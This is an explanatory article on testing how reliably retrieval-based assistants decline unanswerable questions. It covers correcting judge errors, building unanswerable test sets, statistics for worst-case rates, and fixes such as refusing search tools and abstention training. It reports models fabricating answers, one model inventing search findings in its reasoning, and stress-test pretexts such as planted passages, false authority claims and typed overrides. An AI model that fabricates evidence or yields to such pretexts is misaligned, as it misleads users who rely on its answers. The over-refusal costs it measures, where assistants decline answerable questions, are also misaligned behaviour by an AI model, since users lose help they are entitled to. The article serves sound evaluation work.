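Two tests show this problem in practice. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the checker found 85.8% of unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. At that rate, for every 100 unsupported claims, it would wrongly flag about 128 supported ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compared four ways of retrieving evidence from heart-disease guidelines. With the best one, an audit confirmed 50.6% of the flagged claims as hallucinations,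 so counting every flagged claim as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the apparent number. That version searched only the relevant sections of the guidelines, which removed passages that, like the paragraph on departing staff, matched a claim's wording but came from the wrong context.

A claim checker used alone also handles refusals badly. "The handbook has no rule on selling leave" is itself a claim, and no passage states it, so the checker may flag a correct refusal as unsupported. It seems better to ask a judge first whether the reply gives a specific answer, then run the claim checker only on replies that do. For questions the assistant should refuse, the first step is enough to count refusals. The second step shows whether the assistant fabricated an answer or repeated something false in the corpus, like the planted names in Setiawan's test.

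### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of error, and their effect on the refusal rate depends on the true rate. Let $s$ be the share of refusals that the judge recognises and $t$ the share of non-refusals that it recognises. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. If the true refusal rate is $r$, the judge will on average report

$$o = s\,r + (1 - t)(1 - r)$$

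The first term counts the refusals the judge labels correctly, and the second counts the other replies it mislabels as refusals. Suppose the judge correctly labels 95% of refusals and 80% of non-refusals.

| True refusal rate | Real refusals recognised | Other replies labelled as refusals | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.25% | 1% | 91.25% |
| 20% | 19% | 16% | 35% |

The judge understates the refusal rate by about four points in the strong condition and overstates it by 15 in the weak one. In the weak condition, four-fifths of the replies aren't refusals, so the judge has many more answers to misclassify as refusals. With this judge, a condition in which the assistant never refused would still score about 20%. The reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 80%, and the error grows as the true rate falls. The worst-case refusal rate therefore usually comes from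 the condition whose rate the judge overstates most.

In the earlier example with five conditions, this judge would raise the worst-case rate from 60% to 65% and lower the rate for plain questions from 98% to 93.5%. The gap would shrink from 38 points to 28.5.

Solving the equation for $r$ recovers the true rate:

$$r = \frac{o + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

For a reported rate of 35%, the corrected rate is (0.35 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%. For 91.25%, it is 0.7125 / 0.75, or 95%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and estimates $s$ and $t$ from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have also labelled.

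The correction works poorly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With the judge above, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes 1.3 points after correction. With a judge that recognised only 70% of refusals and 50% of other replies, the denominator would be 0.2, and the same error would become five points.

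The formula can also give an impossible rate. If the judge above gave a refusal rate of 15%, the corrected rate would be about −7%. A tester can reasonably report this as "close to zero", but should also check the estimate of $t$.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related failure in a judge that checks customer-service agents for defects. On one test set, the judge reported no defects. The formula cannot recover the true number from a count of zero, because a judge that misses most defects may report zero whether there are a few or many. A report of "no fabrications found" therefore means little until someone has tested the judge on known fabrications. The paper also warns against mixing units. For example, an error rate measured per claim cannot correct a refusal rate measured per reply.

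A tester also cannot apply the correction directly to the every-pretext refusal rate, which counts a question only if the assistant refuses it under every pretext. If the assistant refuses a question under all five pretexts, a judge that recognises 95% of refusals will label all five correctly about 77% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. People may need to recheck questions that failed because of a single label.

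### Checking the judge in each condition

So far the judge has had the same error rates everywhere, but a pretext can change how replies look as well as whether the assistant refuses. A refusal written in character may be hard to recognise, which lowers $s$. A near-miss passage may produce more replies that decline and then answer, which lowers $t$. In one example from RAG-Safety-Bench, a Qwen model replied that the documents lacked the requested information, then stopped when the documents were random but went on to answer when they were on topic.

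Suppose this happens in the planted-passage condition, where the true refusal rate is 60%, and the judge recognises only 50% of non-refusals there. It will report a refusal rate of 0.95 × 60% + 0.50 × 40%, or 77%. If the tester corrects this using the 80% measured elsewhere, the result is 76%, which is still 16 points too high. Using the correct 50% gives (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.45, or 60%. The mistake could also hide which condition is worst. A condition with a true refusal rate of 70%, where the judge still recognised 80% of non-refusals, would score 72.5% and appear worse than the planted-passage condition.

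Published tests give some reason to expect such differences. In Jordan's runs on benchmark prompts, the two judges disagreed on 18.3% of replies when the request came first in the conversation and on 11.1% when it came later. The UNICC audit's judge was also much less reliable on answerable questions than on ones the assistant should refuse. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, using a judge that had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The calibration set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper describes applying the same error rates to those pairs as plausible but untested.

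The same caution applies when comparing two assistants. Phrase matching overstated refusals for GPT-5 mini and understated them for Claude Opus 5, so correcting one assistant's figure with the error rate measured on the other would have made that figure less accurate.

Within each condition, the tester should sample both replies that the judge labelled as refusals and replies that it didn't, and have a person label them without seeing the judge's labels. If one label makes up a larger share of the sample than of the full set, the tester must weight the counts before calculating $s$ and $t$. A strong condition may produce too few non-refusals to estimate $t$. In the handbook example, plain questions produce only two, but with so few, $t$ hardly affects the reported rate. The planted passage produces 40, so $t$ matters much more and is easier to measure.

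For a test with 100 questions per condition, it may be simpler for people to read every reply in the weakest conditions and skip the correction. To choose those conditions, they should first check a sample of replies from every condition, because the weakest one may be in the middle of the judge's ranking.

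## How are the test questions built, and how many are needed?

Faulty questions make the refusal rate misleading even when the judge is perfect. Suppose five of a tester's 100 "unanswerable" questions do have answers in the handbook. An assistant that handles every question correctly will score 95%, and one that refuses everything will score 100%.

Testers can collect existing unanswerable questions, alter a question that has an answer (or the passage that answers it), or generate new questions from the corpus.

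| Method | For the handbook | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Use questions that the personnel office couldn't answer from the handbook | Real employees asked them | There may be few, and the labels go out of date |
| Alter | Delete the carry-over rule, then ask about carrying over leave | The original question serves as a control | Another page may repeat the rule |
| Generate | Have a model write questions on nearby topics | Large numbers are cheap | The answer may be somewhere in the corpus |

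### Collecting questions

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions. Its team shortlisted 82 datasets from earlier research, kept 17, and made three more by altering maths and science tests. They sorted the questions into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer has changed since the model's training, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intent is unclear. The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. A small judge model labels whether each response abstains, and it was right on 88% of a hand-checked sample.

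Collected questions need careful checking. The team rejected a version of Natural Questions, a set of web-search queries, because models could answer many of its "unanswerable" queries without the accompanying passage. Such queries could still help test an assistant like the handbook one, which shouldn't answer from memory.

Labels can also go out of date. For one dataset about current events, the team marked a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between October and December 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. A model trained in 2026 may well know the new answer. The label on a question about selling leave will go out of date in the same way if the company writes a rule on it.

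Public questions can also leak into training data. AbstentionBench includes the CoCoNot dataset and tests Tülu models, whose developers had used CoCoNot's training portion. AbstentionBench has no private test set and warns that scores may become inflated over time.

On the benchmark, two models with added reasoning training, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in maths and science, which reasoning training is meant to improve. When the team let s1.1 reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

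Both are open-weight models from early 2025, and the same experiment on OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, so the finding may not apply to current models. Averages also obscure how much the scores varied between datasets, from almost perfect on questions nobody can answer to almost zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

### Altering questions and passages

For example, the team altered medical questions that came with a patient's history by deleting the history, and kept the original versions as well. They altered maths problems by deleting everything before the final question. If a model solves the original and also gives a number for the stripped version, it has probably invented the missing facts.

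Muhamed and colleagues developed this method much further in RefusalBench, released in October 2025 and published in March 2026. They wrote 176 instructions for introducing a flaw, about ten for each combination of their six causes and three intensities. Low-intensity flaws are the mild ones that a model should resolve. At medium intensity it should clearly refuse, and at high intensity the flaw is severe, often a logical paradox. They then built the test in five steps:

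1. Choose 100 questions that leading models answer correctly, so that later failures come from the flaw and not from a hard question.
2. Have four models rewrite the question or its passages according to one of the instructions.
3. Have the same four models check every rewrite.
4. Keep a rewrite only if all four approve it.
5. Have a human expert audit a sample.

They did this once with a single passage per question, which produced 1,600 test items, and once with ten passages, which produced 1,506.

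The unanimous vote was necessary because the models were unreliable judges of each other's rewrites. On the single-passage set, they approved 91.0% of their own rewrites on average but only 82.1% of other models' rewrites. Agreement between some pairs of models was barely better than chance. On the ten-passage set, Nova-Pro approved almost everything, so the other three models effectively decided the vote there.

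The expert checked 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the ten-passage items. An item could fail for clumsy wording or a wrong label. If half the failures had wrong labels, several points of a model's score on the ten-passage set would be unreliable.

The best "refusal accuracy" in RefusalBench was 73.0% with one passage, by Claude-4-Sonnet, and 47.4% with ten, by DeepSeek-R1. A refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the code for the right reason, so a model could refuse and still fail. Suppose an employee asks for the Leeds office's travel budget and the handbook gives only a company-wide total. An assistant that replies "the handbook doesn't contain that figure" has refused correctly, but it would score zero in RefusalBench if it chose the code for missing information instead of the one for the wrong level of detail.

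Requiring the right reason for a refusal lowers scores considerably. With one passage, GPT-4o refused 88.4% of the questions it should have refused but gave the right reason in only 54.1% of those refusals, so its refusal accuracy was about 48%. Claude-4-Sonnet answered only about 11% of such questions, so its plain refusal rate must also have been well above 73.0%. Models tended to give "missing information" as the reason even when another reason applied. No model scored above 31.1% on questions at the wrong level of detail, but many of those failures were refusals with the wrong reason. A tester therefore can't use these scores as worst-case refusal rates.

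On the ten-passage set, models often answered when they should have refused. Nova-Premier, for example, answered 53.7% of the questions it should have declined. Extra reasoning reduced abstention in AbstentionBench but made almost no difference here. Letting Claude-4-Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Claude-4-Sonnet also wrote some of the questions, helped to check all of them and judged the replies on the single-passage set, so its first place there should be read with some caution. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

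The simplest way to alter the handbook is to delete a rule. The tester has to delete every copy of it, including any mention in the new starters' guide or the FAQ. Deletion also leaves traces, such as a contents page that still lists the missing section, and a model might refuse because of them. Muhamed and colleagues accept that their artificial flaws may not capture the messiness of real documents.

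### Generating questions from a corpus

Peng and colleagues built UAEval4RAG, a tool that takes any corpus and can generate questions on topics it never mentions. To produce these out-of-database questions, the tool extracts key phrases from the corpus, finds recent news articles about them, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then searches the corpus with the question and has a model check that none of the retrieved passages contains the answer. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 100 requests for each of two corpora, covering all of the tool's six categories, and found that 92% fitted the intended category.

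A joint score gives 70% of its weight to correctness on answerable questions and 30% to acceptable replies to the rest. One system using GPT-4o scored 75.11%, although only 17.0% of its replies to underspecified requests were acceptable.

A different team, also with a first author named Peng, starts from the documents themselves. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2024), in *ELOQ*, call their method "guided hallucination", and the UNICC audit used it too. Applied to a handbook page, it would work like this:

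1. A model lists the page's main claims, such as "staff can carry over five days" and "carried-over days expire in March".
2. Software hides a third of the claims, and the model guesses what they were without seeing the page. It might guess that staff can sell spare days.
3. The process repeats with other claims hidden, for several rounds.
4. The model discards guesses that the page supports and writes a question about each of the others.
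5. It discards any question that the page answers.

ELOQ generated more than 10,000 unanswerable questions and about 9,000 answerable ones from 2,000 news articles. The labels were correct for 94.91% of a sample of 216. The unanswerable questions stay close to their source articles, which makes them good near-miss tests. But many also assume an invented claim is true, so they mix missing information with false premises. A tester who wants separate rates for the two would have to sort the questions by hand.

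The large number of questions allows comparison between topics. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised 71.0% of the questions as unanswerable overall, but 60.0% in science and 82.4% in sport. With roughly a thousand questions per topic, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

Liu, Li and colleagues generate harder questions, called CRUMQs, that combine several facts (*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, 2025). A model writes each question from two to six chunks of text, at least one of which comes from a recent article outside the corpus. For some questions, the corpus supplies part of the answer but lacks one essential fact. An example for the handbook might be "Who approves requests to sell leave in the Leeds office?" The handbook names the Leeds manager but has no rule on selling leave. In the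 team's tests, systems gave fewer acceptable replies as questions required more steps.

### Checking the whole corpus

None of these three methods checks the entire corpus. ELOQ checks the source article, UAEval4RAG checks the passages its search returns, and Liu and colleagues check the ten highest-ranked chunks. ELOQ's check is enough if the model sees only that article, but if the assistant can search all 2,000 articles, another may contain the answer.

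Using a search to check that a question is unanswerable is risky because the assistant uses a search too. If both searches miss the same page, the tester labels an answerable question as unanswerable, the assistant refuses it, and the test counts a retrieval failure as a success. An assistant that found the page and answered the question would lose a point.

Some of Liu and colleagues' results may reflect this problem. Systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 12% to 19% of the supposedly unanswerable CRUMQs, and to 26% to 39% of questions made with UAEval4RAG. They attribute this to facts the models had learned in training. That probably explains many of the expected answers, but some may have been in the corpus, outside the top ten chunks.

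A handbook is small enough to check completely. If it has 300 passages, a model can compare each of 100 questions with every passage in 30,000 short calls. A larger corpus may require several search methods, a much longer list of results, and people to check the questions that seem doubtful.

The tester should also test the check by mixing in questions whose answers are known to be in the corpus and counting how many it catches. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate questions have answers in the corpus. A check that catches 75% of them leaves five answerable questions among the remaining 85, or about 6%. A check that catches 95% leaves one among 81, or about 1%. Some of the known answers should be in awkward places, such as tables and footnotes, where a check is most likely to miss them.

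### A full test

A test of the handbook assistant could use 100 unanswerable questions and 100 controls that the handbook does answer. Each control should be as similar as possible to its unanswerable partner. For example, "Can I sell unused leave?" could be paired with "Can I carry over unused leave?", and a question about a deleted rule could be paired with the same question asked of the complete handbook. RefusalBench's low-intensity items are another kind of control, used to test whether a model refuses just because something in the passage looks odd.

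The tester asks each of the 200 questions five times under each of the five conditions, starting a fresh conversation every time, which produces 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 replies. The controls get the same pretexts and planted passages, so the test also measures over-refusal under pressure. The tester needs the repeats to estimate how often an assistant refuses every attempt, but they do not replace new questions.

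Some pretexts should stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train the assistant to refuse the particular stories in the test. The tester could write six versions of each pretext, give the developers three, and score the assistant on the other three. Holding back an entire kind of pretext would be better still, because developers who have seen three roleplays may have trained the assistant to handle roleplay in general but not, say, a false claim of urgency.

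Muhamed and colleagues give a mathematical reason for changing the test. The error in an old benchmark's score is at most the sum of two parts:

$$\text{total error} \le \text{sampling error} + \text{drift}$$

Drift is the gap between what the old questions measured when they were new and what the tester wants to measure now. Adding questions reduces sampling error but not drift. If developers have trained on the pretexts and this raises the score by 15 points, a test with 10,000 questions will give a precise figure that is still about 15 points too high. Muhamed and colleagues therefore propose generating new test items for every evaluation. They acknowledge that developers could still train on items made from the same 176 instructions, but a model would then have to apply what it had learned to new questions.

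### How precise is one refusal rate?

If the assistant refuses all 20 questions in one condition, the observed refusal rate is 100%, but an assistant with a true rate of 90% would also refuse all 20 about 12% of the time. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

The familiar "plus or minus" formula fails here, because it gives an interval of zero width when every reply is a refusal. The Wilson interval works better. If the observed rate is $\hat r$ over $n$ questions, its limits are

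$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When the assistant refuses every question, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n + z^2)$. For 20 questions, this is 20/23.84, or about 84%.

| Refusals | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 83.9% |
| 50 of 50 | 92.9% |
| 100 of 100 | 96.3% |
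| 400 of 400 | 99.0% |

A company that wants evidence of a refusal rate above 99% therefore needs about 380 questions in that condition with no failures. A useful estimate of a lower rate takes fewer questions, but still more than many testers use. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way takes about 140 questions if it is near 90% and about 370 if it is near 60%.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Twenty rewordings of "Can I sell unused leave?" are much closer to one question than to 20. If a test has $N$ items in groups of $m$ related ones, a rough effective sample size is

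$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come out the same. RefusalBench's 1,600 single-passage items come from 100 original questions, or 16 per question. If $\rho$ were 0.2, those 1,600 items would be about as informative as 400 independent ones.

The same formula applies to repeated replies. With 100 questions, five replies to each and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 500 replies count as about 167 independent ones. If the assistant always treats a given question the same way, the 500 replies count as only 100.

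### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

Suppose an assistant's true refusal rate is 90% in all five conditions, so its true worst-case rate is also 90%. The tester uses 20 different questions in each condition. The chance of at least 17 refusals in any one condition is 86.7%, and the chance of this happening in all five is 0.867 to the fifth power, or about 49%. So about half the time, at least one condition will score 80% or less.

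The expected lowest score follows from the same reasoning. If $X$ is the number of refusals in one condition with $n$ questions, and there are $m$ conditions, then

$$\text{expected observed minimum} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(X \ge k)^m$$

because the lowest count is at least $k$ only when every condition has at least $k$ refusals. For five conditions with 20 questions each, the result is about 82%, eight points below the true rate.

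| Questions per condition | Expected minimum, 5 conditions | Expected minimum, 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 76% |
| 100 | 86% | 84% |
| 400 | 88% | 87% |

The bias grows with the number of conditions. A tester who tries 20 pretexts will on average report a lower worst-case figure than one who tries five, even if the extra pretexts have no effect.

The bias is smaller when every condition uses the same questions, because the questions that are harder to refuse tend to fail in several conditions at once. It also nearly disappears when one condition is much worse than the rest. In the handbook example, the assistant scored 60% with the planted passage and at least 90% in every other condition, so chance had almost no effect on which condition came last.

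With small samples, the wrong condition can also appear to be the worst. Suppose one condition has a true rate of 80% and the other four have 90%. With 20 different questions in each, the 80% condition gets the single lowest score only about half the time. About 31% of the time, at least one other condition scores lower.

### Getting a trustworthy minimum

Larger samples help with both problems, but the tester must also account for testing several conditions. Five separate 95% intervals are less than 95% likely to all be right. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the five conditions, so each gets a 99% interval. If all five are right, the true minimum lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. For the handbook's invented results, that range is about 47% to 72%, compared with 50% to 69% for the ordinary 95% interval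 for the planted passage alone. If the assistant had refused 20 of 20 questions in every condition, the correction would reduce the lower limit from 84% to 75%.

Muhamed and colleagues' sample-size formula can serve the same purpose. They derived it for repeated rounds of testing, but the argument also works for conditions. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every observed rate is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, a test with $m$ conditions needs at least

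$$n = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

independent questions per condition. When every rate is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, so is the minimum. For five conditions, 95% confidence and a margin of ten points, the formula gives 265 questions per condition. A margin of five points takes 1,060. These numbers are on the high side because the formula allows for any true rate and any relationship between the conditions.

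A tester may also want to know which pretexts cause more failures than asking the question plainly. Because each question appears in every condition, the tester can count how many change from refused to not refused and how many change the other way. If the pretext has no effect, the two kinds of change are equally likely. In the handbook example, suppose the two questions that failed when asked plainly also failed under every pretext, so that all the changes are from refused to not refused. The table gives the probability of getting a split at least this uneven by chance.

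| Pretext | Additional failures | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | 38 | Less than 0.001 |
| False authority | 8 | 0.008 |
| Typed override | 6 | 0.031 |
| Roleplay | 3 | 0.25 |

Liu and colleagues adjust their comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which would work here too. The tester compares the four probabilities, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one that is not below its limit. The probabilities for the planted passage and false authority are below their limits. The probability for the typed override is above its limit of 0.025, although it would have been below the 0.05 limit for a single comparison.

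The most direct way to correct a biased minimum is to test the worst condition again with new questions. The original score is suspect because the tester picked it for being low. The new score doesn't have this bias, so it would be 90% on average in the example with five conditions at 90%. The tester should report the new score alone, because averaging it with the original would bring back part of the bias.

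The new score describes only the condition the tester chose, and another may be worse, so it is sensible to retest the two or three lowest-scoring conditions. With five conditions and a limited budget, a tester could put 50 questions through every condition and then 200 new ones through the lowest three. This takes 850 replies, compared with 1,250 for putting all 250 questions through every condition.

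## What raises the worst-case refusal rate, and at what cost?

A useful intervention has to stop bad answers without stopping too many good ones. Declining every question is the easiest way to raise the handbook assistant's worst-case refusal rate from 60% to 100%, but it would also raise the over-refusal rate to 100%. Engineers can instead add instructions, check the evidence before the model answers, train the model, or check its draft answer before sending it.

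### Repeating the question or the policy

In OffTopicEval, the disguised questions put a long scenario at the end of the prompt, after the company's policy. Lei and colleagues suspected that this weakens the policy's effect on the model, so they added an instruction after the user's message. One version tells the model to rewrite the question in its shortest form and respond to that. The other tells the model to ignore the text above, go back to the system prompt and then respond.

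In the table, "answered" refers to in-job questions and "refused" to reworded off-topic ones, all in English.

| Model | Answered: original | Question shortened | Policy reminder | Refused: original | Question shortened | Policy reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 91.4% | 98.3% | 4.2% | 37.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6% | 88.6% | 86.2% | 24.0% | 73.3% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 95.1% | 90.8% | 84.4% | 27.8% | 75.1% | 80.0% |
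| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 76.3% | 79.7% | 76.4% | 89.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7% | 92.7% | 37.1% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 63.4% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 81.9% | 56.6% | 37.3% | 70.6% | 93.8% |

The paper's headline gains, 23 points from shortening the question and 41 from the policy reminder, are increases in Llama-3.3 70B's composite score. The model's refusal rate on reworded questions rose by more, 33 points with shortening and 81 with the reminder. Both methods raised this rate for every model in the table, but shortening raised Gemma-3 27B's by only about one point and lowered its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 94.2% to 63.8%.

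The loss of in-job answers varied even more. The policy reminder barely reduced the share of in-job questions that Llama-3.3 70B answered, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share from 97% to 57% and halved Gemma's. With the reminder, Mistral 24B answered slightly more in-job questions in English, but far fewer in Chinese (30%, down from 75%) and Hindi (19%, down from 67%). Testing only in English would have missed these drops. PrivacyBench's privacy prompt also had uneven effects, lowering average leakage but making one model leak more.

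TACT-Bench also provides some evidence against reminders. Sending two shop assistants the full policy again just before the customer's manipulative messages didn't lower their failure rate. Timing may explain why this result differs from that of Lei and colleagues, who put their reminder after the user's message. The customer in TACT-Bench could also respond to a refusal, which the test with reworded exam questions didn't allow.

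The handbook assistant would need a differently worded reminder. If the prompt places the retrieved passages above the question, an instruction to disregard the text above could make the model ignore its evidence. The published gains are also for off-topic questions, so they don't show that a reminder would help with an on-topic question that the handbook doesn't answer.

### Search tools that can refuse

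An ordinary search tool returns its best passages even when none of them contains the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested tools that can instead report finding nothing reliable. They gave search agents 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question once with the full index and once after removing the articles that supply the answer and any other passage containing it.

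The first test of how models respond to a refusal used a perfect detector, which always identified when the answer was missing. The table shows how often each model then abstained on the unanswerable questions. Each cell gives the result for Natural Questions first, then HotpotQA.

| Model | Ordinary search | Instruction in system prompt | Tool refuses | Tool refuses and suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
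| Qwen3-8B | 15%, 12% | 20%, 18% | 91%, 97% | 95%, 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21%, 41% | 34%, 51% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16%, 41% | 25%, 47% | 34%, 80% | 70%, 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1%, 2% | 11%, 17% | 2%, 4% | 6%, 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0%, 2% | 21%, 20% | 3%, 5% | 5%, 7% |

The instruction was to answer "unknown" if the search results lacked evidence. For the first three models, a refusal from the tool worked much better than this instruction. A milder version of the refusal, which put a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, raised their average abstention rate only from 24.4% to 29.2%, so withholding the passages seems important.

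Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the tool and answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions on average, but wrong on 35% to 47%, depending on the model and dataset. Even the correct answers would be fabrications in an assistant that must rely on its documents. Neither model is likely to remember a private company's handbook, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would then accept the refusal or guess.

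Real detectors make mistakes in both directions. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several, including one based only on the BM25 scores of the returned passages and another that used a reranker. They set the thresholds on separate questions to keep false refusals within 5% or 10%. The strictest detector had no such limit. It asked a model whether each passage could support an answer or a necessary step towards one, dropped those that couldn't, and refused if none remained. These are the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent:

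| Detector | Tool refused, unanswerable | Tool refused, answerable | Agent abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 15.2%, 12.3% |
| BM25 scores, 5% limit | 16.0%, 37.0% | 5.4%, 7.0% | 25.7%, 25.7% |
| Reranker, 5% limit | 25.7%, 39.3% | 4.3%, 6.0% | 29.2%, 32.0% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46.3%, 61.0% | 8.2%, 11.3% | 45.1%, 45.0% |
| Strict model judge | 61.1%, 71.0% | 28.4%, 34.3% | 53.7%, 57.0% |
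| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 90.7%, 97.3% |

(The paper's text gives the strict judge's false refusals as 28% and 36%, so the second figure differs slightly from its results table.)

Switching from the reranker with a 10% limit to the strict judge caught another 10 to 15 of every 100 unanswerable questions, but it also made the tool refuse on another 20 to 23 of every 100 answerable ones. Even so, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point on each dataset with the strict judge, because the agent could search again after a refusal and the tool counts as having refused if it did so even once. Some refusals probably also replaced answers that would have been wrong. Haiku 4.5 lost more accuracy on HotpotQA, where the tool refused at least once on 52% of the answerable questions and accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

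With a small corpus, engineers can avoid some false refusals by dropping the search. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers. Its original search found only 52.6% of the pages that held the evidence. When the search missed all of them, the model could return nothing but usually cited a page anyway. Chauhan therefore gave the model each whole paper, typically about 19,000 tokens. A short handbook might also fit in the prompt, but engineers would have to test whether the extra text changes how often the model declines unanswerable questions.

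Chandradevan and colleagues used plain questions without pretexts. A user's job title or story can't affect a detector that sees only the search query and the passages, unless these details end up in the query. In an assistant that searches only once, software could send the refusal straight to the user, so the model couldn't override it. But such a detector would let through a planted page that states a false rule, because the page contains an answer.

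### Training the model to abstain

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to recognise when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They began with about 4,600 worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and training favours the ones with the highest rewards. About 30% of the questions in this second stage were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

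| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

These numbers determine how doubtful a question must be before it pays to abstain. Let $u$ be the probability that a question is unanswerable, $a$ the chance of a correct answer if it is answerable, and $c$ the chance of a correct explanation if it is not. Abstaining has the higher expected reward when

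$$u\,(0.3 + 0.7c) > (1-u)(1+a)$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, this happens when $u$ is above 65%. Without the penalty for needless abstention, the last factor would be $a$ instead of $1 + a$, and 41% would be enough. The results changed in the direction that this calculation predicts:

| Version | Refused, unanswerable | "I don't know", answerable | Correct, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
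| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Abstain-R1's refusal rate on unanswerable questions was almost 59 percentage points higher than the original model's, while its rate of needless abstention was only 1.6 points higher. However, the test draws on the same datasets as the training examples. On two benchmarks that Liang and colleagues kept out of training, the refusal rate rose less, from 30.0% to 40.1% on one and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the other. Since the original model already refused 82.3% of unanswerable questions on the second benchmark, its 9.4% refusal rate above can't reflect a general unwillingness to abstain. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved most of the gain on the main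 test without any training, but with the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, this improved the explanations and not the refusal rate.

The last row shows that training can also remove refusals. Search-R1, which was also tested in the experiment where search tools could refuse, fits the same pattern. Its developers rewarded it for matching the expected answer and never for replying "unknown". It abstained on less than 1% of unanswerable questions even when the perfect detector refused every search. In 72% of its wrong replies, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned.

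Liang and colleagues did not test an assistant with a search step or any of the usual pretexts. Abstain-R1 may have learned to detect when a maths problem is missing a number without getting better at detecting when a paragraph covers only departing staff.

Lei and colleagues added a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour without retraining it. They derived the vector by comparing the model's activity under the real policy with its activity under a reversed one. In one medical-appointments agent, this raised refusal of reworded questions from 0% to 39% but lowered in-job answers from 77% to 65%. These results are for the best layer and strength out of many, so the true gain may be smaller. They conclude that the method offers little benefit.

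### Checking the draft before sending it

The claim checkers described earlier can also decide whether a user gets to see a reply. Barua, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CiteGuard-RAG*, use one in this way:

1. If the search finds too little evidence, the system refuses immediately.
2. Otherwise, the model drafts an answer and cites its sources.
3. Software checks that each sentence cites a retrieved passage and is similar enough to it in wording or meaning.
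4. If the draft passes, the system sends it. If it fails, the model gets one more try.
5. If the second draft also fails, the system sends a stock refusal.

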